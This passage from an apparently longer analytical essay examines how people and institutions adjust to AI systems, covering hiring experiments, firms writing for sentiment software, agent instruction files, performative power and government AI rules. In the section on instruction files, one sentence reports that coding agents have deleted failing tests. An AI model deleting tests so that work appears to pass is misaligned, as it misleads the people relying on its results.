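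The embellishers in Lakhiwal's study had therefore anticipated the software fairly well, at least in thinking that exaggeration would do them no harm. Exaggerating served neither the employer nor honest rivals, and it would have been a poor strategy with a human. But *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), which reports a field experiment with over 3,000 real applicants for technology jobs on a large recruitment platform, suggests that such behaviour need not ruin the assessment. Scores from a commercial AI tool were generally at least twice as good as professional recruiters' scores at predicting how applicants were doing in the labour market a year later.

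The same experiment shows how easily a reaction to something else can be mistaken for a reaction to AI. Applicants who had to record answers with no interviewer present were 45 percentage points less likely to continue than applicants who faced no interview. A live online interview reduced continuation by only 17 points. About half of those assigned to recorded interviews were in groups with human evaluators, and Avery and colleagues attribute the drop to the recorded format, which applicants thought less fair and more competitive.

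In *Human-AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke (2026) did find that the involvement of a large language model in evaluation itself deterred people from applying, especially women. Women with little taste for competition received the best objective evaluations of any group under pure AI assessment, yet they were the least likely to apply. An employer could not detect this from its applications, because the women who misjudged the system did not apply.

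### Work for an AI grader

Applicants have an obvious reason to try to impress an assessor. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, tested whether people also do a paid task differently when an AI will grade it. In November 2024 they recruited 208 people in the United States to write captions of 150 to 400 characters for 20 photographs of daily life. They told about half that ChatGPT would judge the captions on how interesting, effortful and accurate they were, and told the others that a human would. A caption earned a dollar if it ranked in the top 30 per cent for its photograph among captions with the same kind of evaluator, so lenient marking by ChatGPT would not improve anyone's chance of being paid.

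People with the AI grader wrote longer captions, averaging 251 characters rather than 229, but spent less time on each, 85 seconds rather than 94. For a given length, their captions were 12 to 21 per cent of a standard deviation worse, whether doctoral students or an AI model graded them. People with the AI grader were also nearly twice as likely to use outside tools, such as another chatbot, an increase of 9.7 percentage points. The researchers inferred this mainly from pasted text, which is an imperfect sign. Captions written with outside help tended to be better, so the extra help didn't explain the lower quality.

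Two different motives could explain this pattern. The workers may have written more because they expected ChatGPT to give longer captions higher marks. Or they may have cared less about how a machine judged them. Almog and colleagues cite earlier research in which the presence of other people deterred dishonesty, and a worker might submit pasted text to a machine when she would be embarrassed to pass it off on a graduate student. Under the second explanation, behaviour changed because the workers no longer had a human reaction to anticipate, much as the benefits manager has fewer reactions to foresee once software replaces her clerks. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by telling half the workers that length won't affect ChatGPT's marks. If their captions shrink to the length of those written for a human, the workers had been writing more because they thought ChatGPT rewarded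 length.

Almog and colleagues also cite their earlier work on professional tennis, where introducing AI assessment changed the number and kinds of mistakes umpires made. But no human had checked the calls before, so the umpires may have been responding to being checked at all.

Employers have a strong reason to create more situations like these. Grading all the captions with AI cost the researchers $11.67 and took about a day of programming. The human grading cost $6,480 and took three graduate students an average of 54 hours each.

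### Company reports and public data

Listed companies were writing for machine readers long before ChatGPT. American companies file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and investors download them in bulk and score their tone with software, often by counting negative words. Many early programs used a general-purpose word list from Harvard, which counts words such as "liability" and "tax" as negative even though they are routine in accounts. In 2011 the finance scholars Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list made for financial documents, and it became a standard tool.

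In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (2020), Cao, Jiang and colleagues used the publication of the new list to test whether companies were writing for the software, which managers would be unlikely to admit. They found that words on the new list became rarer relative to words on the Harvard list, only after 2011, and mainly at companies whose reports machines often downloaded. This suggests that companies were writing for the software, because a general shift to a more cheerful tone should have made words on both lists rarer together.

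Companies with many machine readers differ from others in size and in the investors they attract, and their readers weren't assigned at random. Still, it is hard to think of a reason other than machine readership for those companies to start avoiding the words on one particular list just after it was published. The study is better evidence that organisations adjust to machine readers than a survey of managers would be, because it doesn't depend on what managers say about their motives.

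This adjustment fits the argument about vendors and users better than the dependence view. Managers who avoid the word "impairment" fear that investors will sell, and the software matters to them because investors act on its scores. The adjustment may also have weakened the software, since a word list reveals less about a company that writes with the list in mind. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* calls this pattern "self-undermining" because the harder a system exploits regularities in past data, the more reason other people have to behave differently, until the regularities no longer hold.

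Today's language models read whole passages in context, so avoiding a few words probably achieves much less than it did in 2011. A company that wants these models to rate its text favourably would have to change the tone of its explanations, and researchers have no public list they can use to check for such changes.

Some public bodies now make such changes openly and on official advice. In January 2025 the US Department of Commerce, whose agencies publish the census and much of the country's economic and weather data, issued guidelines called *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Open Data*. They encourage agencies to describe each dataset in terms that both people and software can interpret, to use open machine-readable formats and standard vocabularies, and to state clearly what users may do with the data. For example, if a file contains two unemployment figures for the same month and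 doesn't explain that only one is adjusted for seasonal hiring, a chatbot may give a user the wrong one.

Guidance of this sort shows what officials think should change, but measuring how much has changed would require comparing datasets from before and after. The guidance also concerns systems that the statisticians may never use. They can work without chatbots, but they expect the public to ask chatbots for figures and want the answers to be accurate.

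### Instructions and languages for coding agents

Software teams are more like the benefits office, because they adjust to systems they rely on themselves. A coding agent is an AI system that reads a project's files, edits them and runs tests with little supervision. Many teams now keep a file of instructions for these agents alongside their code, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. It might give the command that runs the tests, name a folder the agent should leave alone, and specify which date library the project uses. A team writes such a file because it expects the agent to make mistakes without it, so the file records how the team adjusted in advance, often with a dated history of every change.

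Some of these adjustments may be misguided. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen et al., 2026) compared how agents performed on programming tasks with and without instruction files. The files tended to lower the agents' success rate and raised the cost of running them by more than a fifth, partly because the agents followed instructions that the task didn't need. Teams that write long files to make their agents more reliable may therefore be making them less reliable, although results could differ with the next generation of agents.

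Choosing a programming language is a bigger commitment than writing an instruction file, and the evidence on whether AI influences that choice is harder to interpret. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where many programmers store their code, announced in its 2025 Octoverse report that TypeScript had overtaken Python and JavaScript as the site's most used language. TypeScript is a version of JavaScript in which programmers can state what kind of value each variable holds, so that a checking program can catch mismatches before the code runs. GitHub suggested that AI was part of the reason for TypeScript's rise, because the same checks catch mistakes in code that AI writes.

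That explanation is plausible, but GitHub sells an AI coding assistant and so has a commercial interest in it. TypeScript had also been gaining users for years, and popular tools for building websites now set up new projects in it by default. GitHub's totals don't show whether a team chose TypeScript for one of these reasons or to suit an AI system. Records of why particular teams switched would be much better evidence.

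Models can also influence which programming language people use without anyone adjusting to them. In *LLMs Love Python* (2025), Twist and colleagues gave eight language models programming problems that any language could solve, and the models chose Python at least 90 per cent of the time. If thousands of programmers simply accept that suggestion, Python spreads because the models default to it, not because programmers anticipated what the models would do.

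### Changes that people would want anyway

One way to compare these changes is to ask whether people would still want them if the AI systems disappeared. They would certainly keep clear descriptions of datasets, because students and journalists also need to know whether an unemployment figure is seasonally adjusted. They might keep about half of a typical instruction file. The command that runs the tests is useful to a new colleague, but a reminder not to delete failing tests is mostly there because agents have deleted them. Companies would have no reason to keep avoiding the words on a finance word list, and their use of milder words for bad results may have left human readers worse informed all along.

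Changes with wide benefits are the least harmful, but they are also the weakest evidence of influence because there are other reasons to make them. Statisticians had been asking for better documentation for decades, so an agency that pays for it may have done so because of AI, or may have used AI to justify something it already wanted. A shorter, clearer form at the benefits office would be similarly ambiguous. The retyped addresses are better evidence, because no clerk or claimant gains anything from the new format.

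A change can also start in one category and end in another. Suppose the office rewrites its guidance notes in short sentences so that the software can quote them to claimants, and claimants also find the notes easier to read. A year later, the vendor advises repeating the name of the benefit in every sentence so that the software retrieves passages more reliably. The office follows this advice, which helps the software but makes the notes longer and more tiresome to read.

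### Performative power

*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) proposes a way to measure such effects. It is part of the study of predictions that change what they predict. For example, a forecast of heavy traffic on one road can empty that road by sending drivers to another. *Performative Prediction* (2023) introduces the subject through results from the 1950s by Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon.

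Performative power is the largest average change in participants' data that a firm could cause by changing its algorithm:

P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

U is the set of participants and |U| is their number. F is the set of algorithms the firm could deploy. For a participant u, z(u) is that person's current data, and z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm deployed algorithm f. The function "dist" measures how far apart the two are, E averages over chance, and the sum adds up everyone's distance. "Sup", short for supremum, gives the largest average that any available algorithm would produce.

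Suppose a company screens three job applicants on how analytical each claims to be, using a seven-point scale. It could reward analytical answers or intuitive ones.

| Applicant | Claim now | If the company rewards analysis | If the company rewards intuition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 6 (moves 2) | 3 (moves 1) |
| Ben | 5 | 6 (moves 1) | 3 (moves 2) |
| Chloe | 6 | 6 (moves 0) | 3 (moves 3) |
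| Average move | | 1 | 2 |

If these are the only two options, the company's performative power is 2, even if it never rewards intuition. Performative power therefore measures a capacity, like the capacity to control people, which Bales distinguishes from actually controlling them.

In practice nobody can try every algorithm, but the effect of any one of them sets a minimum for a firm's power. As a rough illustration, in Goergen and colleagues' experiment that included a no-assessment group, naming an AI assessor instead of a human one raised the average claim from 5.60 to 5.85. If a firm could choose which assessor to announce, its power over these claims would be at least 0.25 points. The true figure could be higher, because people who move in opposite directions cancel out when averages are compared, but not when the distance each person moved is added up.

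The measure, P, also indicates when a firm has reason to steer people. Hardt and colleagues compare a firm that fits its predictions to existing data with one that accounts for how people will respond. They prove that the first firm's expected loss, meaning its average prediction error once people have responded, exceeds the lowest it could achieve by at most 4 × L × P, where L is how sharply the loss changes as the data change. If L is 0.5 and P is 0.1, accounting for people's responses can reduce the loss by at most 0.2. A video platform with little power over its creators might as well base its predictions on the videos they already make. One with a lot of power may do better by rewarding videos of a uniform kind, whose popularity is easier to predict.

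In the model, the more participants depend on a service, the more they will put up with to suit its algorithm. They will accept any burden up to the value they get from the service, so a monopoly can change their behaviour a lot. Competition and outside options reduce performative power, and two firms that offer perfect substitutes can have none. Emerson's example of the children shows the same relation between alternatives and power. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Digital Platforms, Power and Work* gives the example of a traffic service with millions of users. The service's predictions would affect traffic less if a rival took some of its drivers.

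Every version of the definition assigns the power to the firm, because it is based on what would happen if the firm acted differently. A high value therefore can't show that the firm has the influence rather than the AI system. It can even attribute the effects of other people's mistakes to the firm. The applicants in Goergen and colleagues' experiments, for example, changed their behaviour because of their own beliefs about AI, before any algorithm had scored them.

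The definition is also likely to miss the adjustments that the dependence view relies on most. Suppose the benefits office bans handwritten letters because the software misreads them, and the vendor has no version that reads them well. The ban would stay in place whichever algorithm the vendor deployed, so the distance is zero and the ban adds nothing to the vendor's performative power. If the vendor later develops a version that reads handwriting, F grows to include it, and the office could drop the ban if that version were deployed. The ban would then count, and the vendor's measured power would rise, even though the office would see the new version as a repair.

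### Files that AI systems may not read

Some organisations may be adding a file to their websites for AI systems that don't read it. In September 2024 Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research company Answer.AI, proposed the file, called llms.txt. It would contain a short plain-text description of the site and links to its most important pages, so that a language model wouldn't have to process menus and advertisements. Many sites have since added one, particularly those with documentation for programmers, and some consultants recommend it to companies that hope chatbots will mention them.

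There was little evidence in the proposal's first year that AI systems read these files. In 2025 John Mueller, who advises website owners for Google, said that he knew of no AI service that claimed to use llms.txt, and that owners could see from their server logs that the services didn't request it. He compared it to the keywords tag, a line of hidden text that owners once filled with search terms and that search engines later ignored. Google has an interest in the matter, because it would rather owners worked on their ordinary pages. AI companies can also change what their systems fetch without announcing the change, and a coding agent will open the file if a programmer tells it to.

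A site owner can check her server log to see whether AI companies' crawlers request llms.txt. If the log shows 10,000 visits from them in a month and none requested the file, those crawlers aren't reading it. If 500 did request it, she still doesn't know whether the file affected any answer. She could test that by putting a harmless fact only in the file, then asking several chatbots about it.

An unread llms.txt file isn't enough to show misanticipation, because its owner may have no false belief. They might have spent ten minutes writing it in case a chatbot reads it one day. But a company that pays a consultant to rewrite the file every month, because it thinks ChatGPT will otherwise leave the company out, would be conforming to a wish that people at OpenAI may never have had.

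## Are rules shaped, or left unmade, to keep AI systems running?

A server log records requests for a file, but there is no similar record of the rules that officials thought of and dropped. The political scientist Nelson Polsby doubted that anyone could overcome this difficulty. In *Power*, Lukes (1974) quotes his argument that every event has infinitely many alternatives, and that outsiders who choose which ones matter are likely to prejudice their results. Polsby made an exception for outcomes that a significant number of local people wanted and didn't get.

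### Dirty air in Gary

In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), Matthew Crenson asked why some American cities had made dirty air a political issue much later than others. Differences in pollution and in the make-up of the population could not fully explain it, so he compared two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana that were equally polluted and had similar populations. East Chicago acted to clear its air in 1949, but Gary did nothing until 1962.

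Crenson's explanation was that Gary depended on one company. US Steel had built Gary and was responsible for its prosperity, while East Chicago had several steel companies. Gary also had a strong party organisation, which East Chicago lacked when it passed its ordinance. For years, Crenson argued, US Steel's reputation for power was enough to keep anyone in Gary from raising the issue of pollution. When the issue came up, largely because the state or federal government might step in, the company still influenced what the ordinance contained, though it seldom intervened directly. One campaigner, who wished there had been a fight, remembered executives who nodded, agreed that pollution was terrible and then did nothing either way.

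Power is harder to study when there is no open conflict. As Lukes points out, when two sides openly disagree, an observer knows what the losing side would have done if it had won. Without open disagreement, the observer has to show by other means that people would have acted differently, and also how the powerful party prevented them.

Crenson then tested his explanation on interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Air pollution tended not to become much of an issue where industry had a reputation for power or kept silent about pollution. A strong political party also made the issue less likely to arise, because clean air benefits everyone a little and gives a party few favours to hand out. But where industry had a reputation for power, a strong party made the issue more likely to arise. Crenson attributed this to the party's wish to bargain for industry's influence. Cities preoccupied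 with business development tended to ignore dirty air.

Lukes thought Crenson had met both requirements, but he admitted that Gary was an unusually easy case. Hardly anyone disputes that people would rather not breathe poison, provided they don't lose their jobs for it. Crenson could also point to similar people elsewhere who had demanded clean air. It is much harder to say what claimants at a benefits office would demand if their office used different software.

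### Objections to studying what didn't happen

In the year Crenson's book appeared, Wolfinger complained that nobody, including the people who introduced the idea, had done empirical research explicitly on non-decisions. He thought that the data were hard or impossible to collect, and that even good data would not support sensible conclusions about who has power. If a theory predicts that people left to themselves would protest, and they don't, then either somebody's power has stopped them or the theory is wrong. Wolfinger saw no way to tell which.

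Crenson's book answers the complaint about missing research, and his comparison of cities partly answers the other complaint. If similar people in the next city do protest, the people who don't protest probably want clean air too.

Wolfinger also gives a reason to distrust reputations, which much of Crenson's evidence concerns. He describes Delbert Miller's study of Seattle, which used reputation to identify a "power structure" of big businessmen. The most important local issue at the time was a proposed right-to-work law, which would have stopped unions from making membership a condition of employment. Most of these supposedly powerful businessmen favoured the law, but they anticipated a reaction and were afraid to support it in public. The law failed.

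Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that Bachrach and Baratz had conflated covert control by particular people with a general bias in how a community works. He admired Crenson's ingenuity but thought his comparison of 51 cities had reduced the cities to "statistical artifacts". Debnam accepted that one could ask why a community had failed to act, but he held that the answer concerned community power only if someone had intended the inaction.

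Bachrach and Baratz replied in *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited* (1975) that Debnam's position was contradictory, because he held both that the usual methods for studying decisions could detect such acts and that the acts were unobservable non-events. They praised Crenson's study and conceded that their own idea of interests, which relied on what people think they want, might be too narrow to analyse a community where nobody dissents.

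Debnam's distinction between covert control and bias matters more for AI than it did for Gary. A manager who hides a caseworker's proposal to protect a software contract exercises covert control. An office whose staff have stopped proposing things the software can't do is biased, but there may be no one controlling it. Requiring intention would exclude the second case by definition, along with most of what people mean when they say an AI system has influenced an institution.

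### A checklist for AI

Put together, the study and the objections suggest four things that a researcher should establish before claiming that an institution left a rule unmade to keep an AI system running:

1. **A known grievance.** People inside or outside the institution wanted the rule. This meets Polsby's complaint that a researcher can invent as many missing rules as there are things to disapprove of.
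2. **A comparable institution that acted.** A similar office with different software, or none, made the rule.
3. **A record that the system's needs were considered.** An email, a draft or credible testimony shows that somebody dropped the rule because of what the system would do.
4. **Rival explanations excluded.** Money, law, staffing or politics would not have produced the same result anyway.

The record is the hardest evidence to get. Bachrach and Baratz warned that interviews would be of little use, because the people involved may be unaware of what happened or want to hide it. Lukes suggests an indirect method, which is to watch people at abnormal times, when the usual constraint relaxes. If the software goes down for a fortnight and caseworkers immediately start giving claimants written reasons, the software was probably part of what had stopped them.

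Rival explanations can also be true without ruling out the system's influence. Lukes describes cases in which two causes operate at once and either would have been enough. Suppose the software can't produce reasons and the council also refuses to pay anyone to write them. Neither better software alone nor a bigger budget that required every reason to come from the software would change anything, so a researcher couldn't single out either cause as the one that made the difference.

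### A deadline for federal agencies

Most non-decisions are hard to study because nobody has to choose anything. But the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, required agencies to make a choice by a deadline. Its memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), gave them a year to bring their "high-impact" AI up to a minimum standard. A use is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on matters such as people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies had to test these systems before deployment, assess and monitor their effects, train staff, and give people a way to appeal. They had to stop using any system whose risks they could not properly reduce.

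An agency could also waive a requirement if meeting it would "create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operation". Although such a waiver is an ordinary decision rather than a non-decision, it is useful to researchers because an agency that relies on a system too much to fix it must say so in writing, report it to OMB and publish it.

Federal agencies had an AI risk management deadline of 3 April 2026. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

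| Agency | High-impact uses around the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the compliance records for 90 deployed uses, and retired 4 others or moved them back to development |
| Energy | Reclassified 2 as not high-impact, and reported 1 waiver for a tool outside the category |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified 1, and kept 1 that did not yet meet every requirement |
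| State | Retired 1 pilot, and listed no appeal process for 2 others |
| NASA | Kept 1, with its monitoring plans and independent review unfinished |
| Labor | Listed 1, and said that it had paused or ended any use that fell short |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Published no update |

The named cases are one waiver, three reclassifications, and five uses that agencies retired or pulled back. The real totals are probably higher, because five large departments had published nothing new. NASA and the Environmental Protection Agency effectively gave themselves extensions by carrying on even though work was unfinished.

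These numbers do not suggest that agencies were keeping systems because they couldn't do without them. Energy's waiver covered the independent review of a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons from past work. The department didn't class that tool as high-impact. Veterans Affairs, whose systems help doctors review colonoscopies and breast examinations, withdrew some uses and documented the rest. But the 90 completed forms are weak evidence of good testing, because they could mean either that the systems were sound or that the forms were easy to fill in.

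Reclassification is a better place to look for quiet deference, because it lets an agency keep a system without meeting the requirements or admitting that it needs an exception. The Department of Energy reclassified two uses, Microsoft's Copilot assistant and a related tool for building assistants, both at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The original label may have been wrong, since a program for drafting emails and summarising meetings is seldom the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. Or the laboratory may have wanted to keep Copilot without the paperwork. Minutes of the meeting where officials changed the label might show which explanation is right.

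It is harder to find an innocent explanation for what the Department of Health and Human Services did. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'* reports that the department put two of its nearly 450 uses in the high-impact category. It also removed the few it had marked for extra precautions a year earlier. One of them was work with the company Palantir to analyse border agency data about parents or guardians of children separated from their families. By comparison, Veterans Affairs classed 59 per cent of its listed uses as high-impact.

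Veterans Affairs and Health and Human Services may be less comparable than Gary and East Chicago. Both departments deal with health, and one acted much more than the other, but they may use AI for quite different things. Veterans Affairs runs hospitals, while much of what Health and Human Services does is research, funding and regulation. It would be fairer to compare individual uses, such as two systems that sort patients' records, and ask why one department marked its system and the other did not. Researchers at the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Brookings Institution questioned the department's classifications, which establishes a known grievance, but the other three items on the checklist are missing.

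Politics is also a serious rival explanation. OMB's memorandum orders agencies to "lean forward" on AI and remove unnecessary bureaucratic requirements. An official who reads "high-impact" narrowly may be deferring to the White House, which wants more AI in government, without caring whether any particular system survives. In an August 2026 memorandum, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, explicitly encouraged agencies to use AI to help cut the average hiring time to 80 days, and listed four kinds of use that it generally considers not high-impact.

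According to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*, an AI summary of an applicant's documents is not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the documents before deciding. If the official merely approves what the AI produced, the use is high-impact, and the agency must meet the minimum standard or request a waiver.

So the classification depends on whether the agency has enough people to read the documents. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that a technology official at the Department of Agriculture thought his department did not. If a hiring office lost its reviewers to similar cuts, it could stop using the AI, meet the full standard, or keep describing its summaries as independently reviewed when nobody had time to review them. The last option would bend a rule to keep the system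 running, but the staff cuts would be as much a cause as the system.

The Department of Homeland Security has since made exceptions easier. Its revised directive allows the department's chief AI officer to waive any of the directive's requirements, even outright bans on a use, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The waiver must be consistent with the law and government-wide policy, and the officer must document the technical and operational reasons. By contrast, the National Archives lets its chief AI officer grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

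A new power to grant exceptions doesn't prove that anyone needed one for a system already in use, because the department may want flexibility for systems it hasn't bought yet. The documented reasons would be good evidence if researchers could read them. A waiver would satisfy the third item on the checklist if its stated reason were the backlog that switching a system off would cause, but not if it were an urgent new operation.

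### The Post Office and Horizon

An older British case is much better documented, although it involves no AI. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Faults in the software could make money appear to be missing, and the Post Office held the subpostmasters who ran the branches responsible for the shortfalls. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon, and the Post Office itself brought most of the prosecutions.

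Subpostmasters had complained about Horizon for years when Rod Ismay, a Post Office manager, wrote an internal report in 2010 that defended the system and advised against an independent review. He warned that the Post Office would have to disclose any review in court. He also warned that if the Post Office appeared to doubt its own system, it would have to stop its prosecutions, and the Court of Appeal might ask about people already in prison. The Post Office did not bring in independent investigators until 2012.

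This is a written record of an anticipated reaction. But Ismay foresaw a reaction from judges, who would have cared whether the evidence was sound. Horizon would have kept producing accounts, right or wrong, whatever the review found. The case shows how an institution's reliance on a system can make it dangerous to question that system, but it gives little support to the idea that the software itself had influence. Ismay also seems to have believed that Horizon was reliable, which may instead explain part of his advice.

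Wyn Williams, the retired judge who leads the public inquiry, published the first volume of his report in July 2025. He found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors. The Post Office nevertheless maintained, for practical purposes, the fiction that its data was always accurate. Williams also reported that at least 13 people may have taken their own lives as a result of the scandal. Parliament had quashed most of the convictions by statute in 2024.

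The law of evidence made all this easier. In England and Wales, a 1984 Act had required anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial to show that the computer was working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, thought that the requirement served no useful purpose and was getting harder to meet as computers became more complex. Parliament repealed it in 1999. Courts then presumed that a computer had worked properly unless someone produced evidence that it hadn't, which a subpostmaster could seldom do without access to Fujitsu's error records.

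The repeal is the clearest example here of lawmakers changing a rule so that institutions could keep relying on computers. It concerned computers in general, and it wasn't a non-decision, because it came from an open process with published reasons. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to reform the presumption, but this did not change the law. Any replacement will have to address the practical worry that led to the repeal, because police and prosecutors rely on digital records in nearly every case. Requiring them to prove the reliability of every phone and till would halt many trials, and a minister who foresees this may well propose a weaker rule.

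### Postponed duties and power cuts

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers far more institutions than a single agency's rules do. It imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, including many that screen job applicants or help to decide who receives public benefits. Suppliers must manage the systems' risks, document how they work and make human oversight possible. Most of these duties were to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027. For AI built into products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the new date is August 2028.

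Institutions' reliance on AI may have led European lawmakers to hold back, but other explanations are easier to document. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, signed a public letter asking for a two-year pause. Lawmakers didn't have to anticipate this demand, because the companies made it openly. The Commission was also worried that Europe was falling behind the United States and China, and the American government had been attacking European technology rules.

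Unfinished standards are the strongest reason on the merits for the delay. The Act sets out duties in general terms. European standards bodies were supposed to turn these into technical specifications that companies could follow, but they missed their deadline. A supplier that must make its system "accurate" needs to know how to measure accuracy and what level is enough, so even someone who wanted strict rules had good reason to accept some delay. But lobbying and late standards may each have been enough to cause a delay, as in Lukes's cases with two sufficient causes.

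The original Act is better evidence of concern for systems in use than the postponement is. As passed in 2024, it generally exempted high-risk systems already on the market before the duties applied, unless their design later changed significantly. Systems meant for public authorities had until August 2030 to comply. A benefits office could therefore keep using its existing software for years before it had to meet rules that would apply to a new supplier at once. The exemption also gives the office a reason not to improve the software much, since a significant design change could make the duties apply sooner.

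Even exemptions for existing systems are common in law. Governments often let old buildings keep stairs that would be illegal in new ones, because people planned around the earlier rules and rebuilding is expensive. To show that reliance on AI had a special effect, a researcher would have to find that lawmakers gave AI systems a longer exemption than comparable equipment, or that they dropped a stricter draft after a public authority warned that its services would fail. The postponement covers rarely used systems as well as common ones, which counts against the idea that lawmakers designed it to protect existing services.

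A Texas law passed in 2025 requires very large electricity users, including data centres, to have equipment that lets the grid operator cut their power in an emergency. The requirement covers users that draw at least 75 megawatts and connect after the end of that year. Lawmakers whose main fear was an interruption to AI services would hardly have written this. They evidently feared the anger of households without power more, as one would expect from Culpepper and Thelen's reasoning about voters. But the requirement does not apply to sites that were already connected, and a pause on new grid connections would also leave existing data centres running. Neither measure shows whether a government would shut down AI systems that people already use.

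### Rules that fit the volume of work

Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, proposes a mechanism by which rules could change to suit AI without any lobbying or deliberate concession. A government under pressure to save money sends more of its decisions through AI. The output is uncertain, so officials need rules about which results they can act on and which a person must check. But there are only so many people to do the checking. In Peterson's notation, the government must satisfy

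x × q(m) ≤ H

Here x is the share of official work that goes through the AI process, q(m) is the share of those cases that need further review, and H is the share of all cases that staff can review. The variable m is the width of the band of scores that officials treat as uncertain. A wider band sends more cases to staff.

Suppose the benefits office receives 6,000 claims a month and its caseworkers can review 600, so H is 0.1. If a quarter of the claims go through the software, the office can review 40 per cent of them. If all the claims do, it can review only 10 per cent. It then has to narrow the uncertain band by writing firmer rules, such as one that automatically treats two missing payslips as evidence of undeclared work. The office adopts this rule, perhaps without anyone thinking it is better, because looking into each case, as it used to, would overwhelm the staff.

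This is close to the kind of advance adjustment that the dependence view requires. An observer could easily check whether an office's rules become more rigid as it sends more work through AI while its staff stays the same size. Peterson acknowledges that older paperwork systems can have the same effect. He thinks generative AI differs because agencies can use it for so many tasks, and its uncertain output puts pressure on them to standardise each one.

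Peterson's main concern is what happens when a new government inherits the rules. Firm criteria make it easier to catch officials who break the law openly. They also make it easier for insiders to learn what passes review. A leader who wants to weaken democratic checks can submit a proposal, see why the process flags it, and revise it until it passes. Peterson calls the line between what passes and what gets flagged the "alignment surface". In the simplest version of his model, the chance that such a leader succeeds by this route is

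p = 1 − exp(−(μ₀ + η × x × s))

where s is how far the government has standardised its review, μ₀ is the risk that exists without any of this, and η is how easily insiders can exploit standard rules. For example, let μ₀ be 0.1 and η be 0.8. If x and s are both 0.5, p is about 26 per cent. If both rise to 1, it is about 59 per cent. Safeguards such as limits on who can see the results of internal reviews, or fast appeals, reduce μ₀ or η.

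These figures are invented, not estimated from real agencies. The model also attributes the influence to people rather than to the AI process, which has no goals. The danger comes from a leader who learns to use that process. The government in the model weighs savings against risk and finds that more automation requires more standardisation. It does not hold back from proposing a rule because it fears how the AI will perform.

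The account of repair in Peterson's model bears most directly on whether institutions keep AI systems. After a crisis pushes a government to expand its use of AI, a later democratic government inherits the procedures and the routines built around them. It may undo some of the standardisation, but it stops when the next repair no longer seems worthwhile, which can leave much more standardisation in place than it would have chosen if it had started afresh. This extension of the model treats the scale of the AI system as temporarily fixed, so the difficulty of removing the system is partly assumed rather than derived.

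Nobody has yet tested the mechanism. Peterson offers three predictions without data:

- After a change of government, actions that pass official review but provoke public dispute should be more common where AI procedures cover more work and use more standard criteria.
- The effect should be strongest where insiders get quick feedback from review and can act on it directly, and weaker where AI only advises.
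- Governments should undo crisis expansions only in part, and offices with more AI already installed should undo less.

The last prediction is the easiest to check, because the federal inventories list AI uses agency by agency. A researcher could take agencies that expanded their AI during the same period of tight budgets and see which reduced it once funding recovered. If those with the most AI kept the most, that would fit the prediction, but they might also have kept it because they had bought more of it for work it does well.

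## Does the adjustment hold when someone tries to withdraw the system?

An agency that keeps most of its AI after a budget crisis may value the AI's work, or it may have found that removing it costs too much. Only the second reason suggests leverage, because an agency that keeps a tool for its usefulness is doing what it wants. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how an agency can move from the first reason to the second through decisions that each make sense.

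### How sensible adjustments become leverage

Suppose the benefits office is considering a new safeguard, a written reason for everyone whose claim goes into the slow queue. It values the safeguard at 60 points. The system can't produce such reasons, so the office would have to drop the system. It would then lose 6 points of benefit a year, or 30 over the five years it plans for, plus a one-off 10 points for retraining clerks and converting records. The total loss of 40 points is less than the safeguard's value of 60, so the safeguard passes.

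Now suppose the office postpones the decision and makes one adjustment a year. In the first year it redesigns the form, and in the second it rearranges home visits around the sorted list. Each adjustment makes the system more useful, adding 2 points to the yearly benefit, but also adds 8 to the exit cost because the office has one more thing to undo. At every review the office again looks five years ahead. After n adjustments, dropping the system costs

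C(n) = 5 × (6 + 2n) + (10 + 8n) = 40 + 18n

| Adjustments made | Benefit lost over five years | Exit cost | Total | Safeguard worth 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 10 | 40 | Passes |
| 1 | 40 | 18 | 58 | Passes |
| 2 | 50 | 26 | 76 | Fails |

The safeguard fails after the second adjustment, although the office values it as much as before. Nobody demanded this result, and the vendor may not know that anyone proposed the safeguard.

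Each rise of 18 consists of 10 in extra benefit and 8 in exit cost. Emerson would count both as dependence, since both give the office more to lose. Critics of the dependence view count only the 8 as leverage. Faster payments are a good reason to keep the system, and an office that gives up a safeguard for something it values more has made an ordinary choice. The exit cost, however, doesn't benefit claimants and exists only because of how the office arranged its work in earlier years.

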